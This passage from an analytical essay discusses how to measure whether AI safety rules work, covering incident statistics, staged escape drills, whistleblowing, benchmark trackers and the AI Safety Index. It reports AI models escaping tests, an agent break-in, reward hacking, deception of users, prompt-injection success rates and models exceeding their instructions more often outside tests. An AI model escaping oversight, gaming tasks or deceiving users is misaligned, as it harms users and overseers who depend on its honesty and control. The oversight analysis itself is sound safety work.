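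Both assumptions may make the record look better than it is. If all ten developers rely on the same safeguard and would fail together, ten years of operation provide about ten observations instead of 100, and the bound rises from 3% to 26%. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant as models improve. After five clean years at ten developers, the formula gives a bound of 6%. If the risk had doubled every year, the bound for the fifth year would be about 15%, because most of the record would come from earlier, safer models.

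A clean record is even weaker evidence that a rule reduced the risk. In an earlier example, ten developers had about a 37% chance of a decade without catastrophe if inspections did nothing and a 61% chance if inspections halved the risk. After ten clean years, someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should be only about 62% confident that inspections halved the risk.

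The absence of complaints from employees can be more informative, if employees are free to speak. Miles Brundage argues in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence* that the stronger a company's whistleblower protections, the more a lack of visible complaints counts as evidence against flagrant violations. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a developer is hiding a serious breach, and that nobody raises false alarms. If employees had a 10% chance of revealing such a breach within a year, a year without complaints would lower the chance of a hidden breach to about 18%. If they had an 80% chance of revealing it, a year without complaints would lower the chance to about 5%.

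For now, a lack of whistleblower reports is fairly weak evidence that AI safety rules are working. The Future of Life Institute found that only two of nine leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report.

### Signs that appear sooner

Near misses happen much more often than catastrophes, so they can show a change within months. An evaluator needs a rate, such as escapes per thousand test runs, because a developer that doubles its testing will probably have more escapes. The number of reports also depends on how many incidents people notice and disclose:

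reported incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose there are 200 escapes a year before a law takes effect. Developers notice 20% of them and report a quarter of those, which makes 10 reports. After the law there are 100 escapes, but developers notice 60% and report all the ones they notice. Reports rise from 10 to 60 even though escapes have halved.

A developer could estimate what share of model escapes it notices by staging harmless ones without warning the staff who monitor its models. If the staff catch 30 out of 50, they probably notice about 60% of real escapes that are equally hard to spot. These drills need to vary, or developers will tune their monitoring to the drills, an example of Goodhart's law.

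Reports from several independent sources also help. Coglianese praises a study of corporate crime by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin for combining suspicious activity reports filed with a federal agency, consumer complaints and whistleblower tips instead of relying on counts of prosecutions. The equivalents for AI would be developers' own reports, reports from organisations whose systems AI agents enter, and tips from employees. An increase in all three would probably mean there are more incidents, while an increase in developers' reports alone would more likely mean better reporting.

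This problem could soon affect American figures. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Super Intelligence Force assigned an official in October 2026 to set up incident reporting. The first full year of reports may look alarming even if AI systems behave no worse than before. The figures also depend on what counts as an incident. In *AI #195*, Mowshowitz described another weekly rise in cyber incidents in November, most of which came with assurances that no cyberattack was involved. He wrote that in some cases AI had overloaded a system, or the rush to install security fixes had crashed it. A regulator that counted only attacks would miss those cases.

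Time to detection is another useful measure, since an escaped agent can do less damage if someone stops it within an hour. In the July break-in, OpenAI traced the attack to its own test only after Hugging Face had stopped it. But the average time to detection can rise even when a developer's monitoring improves. Suppose a developer finds four escapes after one, two, three and six hours, an average of three hours. If better monitoring also uncovers an old escape after 20 days, the average rises to about 98 hours. The share of staged escapes that staff catch within an hour is a fairer measure.

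Outsiders can also test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker covering 17 benchmarks, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These companies face much the same laws in California and Europe, so the differences must mostly come from something else, such as how they train their models.

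Another of the tracker's benchmarks tests whether attackers can control a model by hiding instructions in the content it reads. Two of Google's models did best on it, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, one of Nvidia's. An evaluator who used only one of these tests could reach opposite conclusions about Google, depending on which test they used. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests.

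The tracker began too late to show what SB 53 changed. But if Gray Swan repeats the tests with new attacks of similar difficulty, the results could be a baseline for judging later rules, such as the Illinois audits.

Safeguards also need testing in the conditions where people will rely on them. A company can time how quickly staff respond to an alarm on a weekday afternoon, but their response at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may matter more. Evaluators embedded in a company could arrange such a drill, and could also compare a model's conduct in tests with logs of its ordinary use. If the model exceeded its instructions in 1% of test tasks but 4% of similar real ones, the tests would show only a quarter of the real rate. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has said it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

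A decision to delay or withhold a model is harder to fake than a policy document because it costs money. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because of deception towards users, and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. The newer model's low rate of reward hacking suggests that OpenAI fixed at least a related fault, although cheating on a task is different from deceiving a user. Withholding a model is evidence that a rule works only if the rule caused the decision, and no law is known to have required this one. An absence of delays is not necessarily a bad sign, since there may have been no dangerous models to delay.

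### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines many of these indicators. In its newest edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The experts could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

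Three of the domains correspond roughly to what a company promises, what it does and what results.

| Domain | What it mainly examines | Anthropic | Meta | Alibaba Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The published framework | B- | C- | D- |
| Risk assessment | Tests the company has carried out | C+ | D+ | F |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, safeguards and known incidents | B- | D- | C- |

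Meta has published a framework and Alibaba Cloud has not, but Alibaba Cloud got the better grade for current harms. Across all nine companies, good grades for frameworks and current harms tend to go together, with a correlation of about 0.7 on the institute's numerical scale. But nine companies are too few to show that better frameworks prevent harm, and well-funded companies may do better at both.

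The overall grade hides these differences, because a company can make up for a poor safety record with good documents. The current harms grade is more informative about results, though it covers them only partly. The institute calls benchmark performance a floor and acknowledges that many harms, such as wrongful deaths, are difficult to attribute or compare. The current harms domain also covers military use of AI, which is partly a matter of values.

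The Index mostly assesses adequacy and has no domain for adherence. It comes closest on whistleblowing, where it assesses the quality of a company's policy separately from the company's record. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. The institute can't extend this approach very far because it relies mainly on public information and must assume that companies' official reports are true.

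*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the December 2025 edition, stressed the gap between what companies promised and what they did. The July edition stresses that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause. An index that measured only whether companies kept their promises could reward them for promising less.

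SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, between the publication of the two editions. Of the eight companies in both, one had a better overall grade in July, three had the same grade and four had a worse one. These changes do not show that the law made companies less safe, because the institute had added two indicators to the current harms domain and a new member to the panel, the models had changed, and three of the eight companies are Chinese.

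Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Its customers can download its models, adjust them and add whatever safety controls they need. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training. But Mistral can release open models and still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models (eNCA, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*), and both scored higher.

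Other companies gave less specific replies. After the December edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety "at pace with capabilities", while xAI sent what seemed to be an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Neither reply disputes a particular grade. Axios raises the stronger concern that several panel members are prominent researchers and advocates who already worry a lot about advanced AI. That could make the grades harsher overall, but it doesn't easily explain why one company scored better than another.

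### Reading a claim of full compliance

Suppose California announced that every large developer had complied with SB 53 in 2026. A reader could test the claim with five questions that apply equally to a company's framework or a technical standard.

| Question | Answer for SB 53 in 2026 |
|---|---|
| What did the rule require? | Developers had to publish and follow their own frameworks and report a short list of serious incidents. The law set no minimum level of safety. |
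| What changed? | Several developers published fuller frameworks, though some also weakened their promises to pause. It is unclear how much of this the law caused. |
| Who checked? | Mainly the developers themselves. The Attorney General could investigate and sue, but the law required no routine outside audit. |
| What lay outside its reach? | Many escapes that injured nobody, and any danger that a developer's framework left out. |
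| What happened to risk? | Unknown. The models became more capable, and the state had no earlier count of incidents to compare with. |

California could start to answer the last question by asking an outside body to stage the same kinds of escape at every large developer each year. Suppose staff caught 40% of them within an hour in 2027 and 70% in 2029. The improvement might have come from better technology rather than a law. But if the state had chosen at random which developers to audit first, and those developers had improved sooner than the others, the audits would be the more likely cause.
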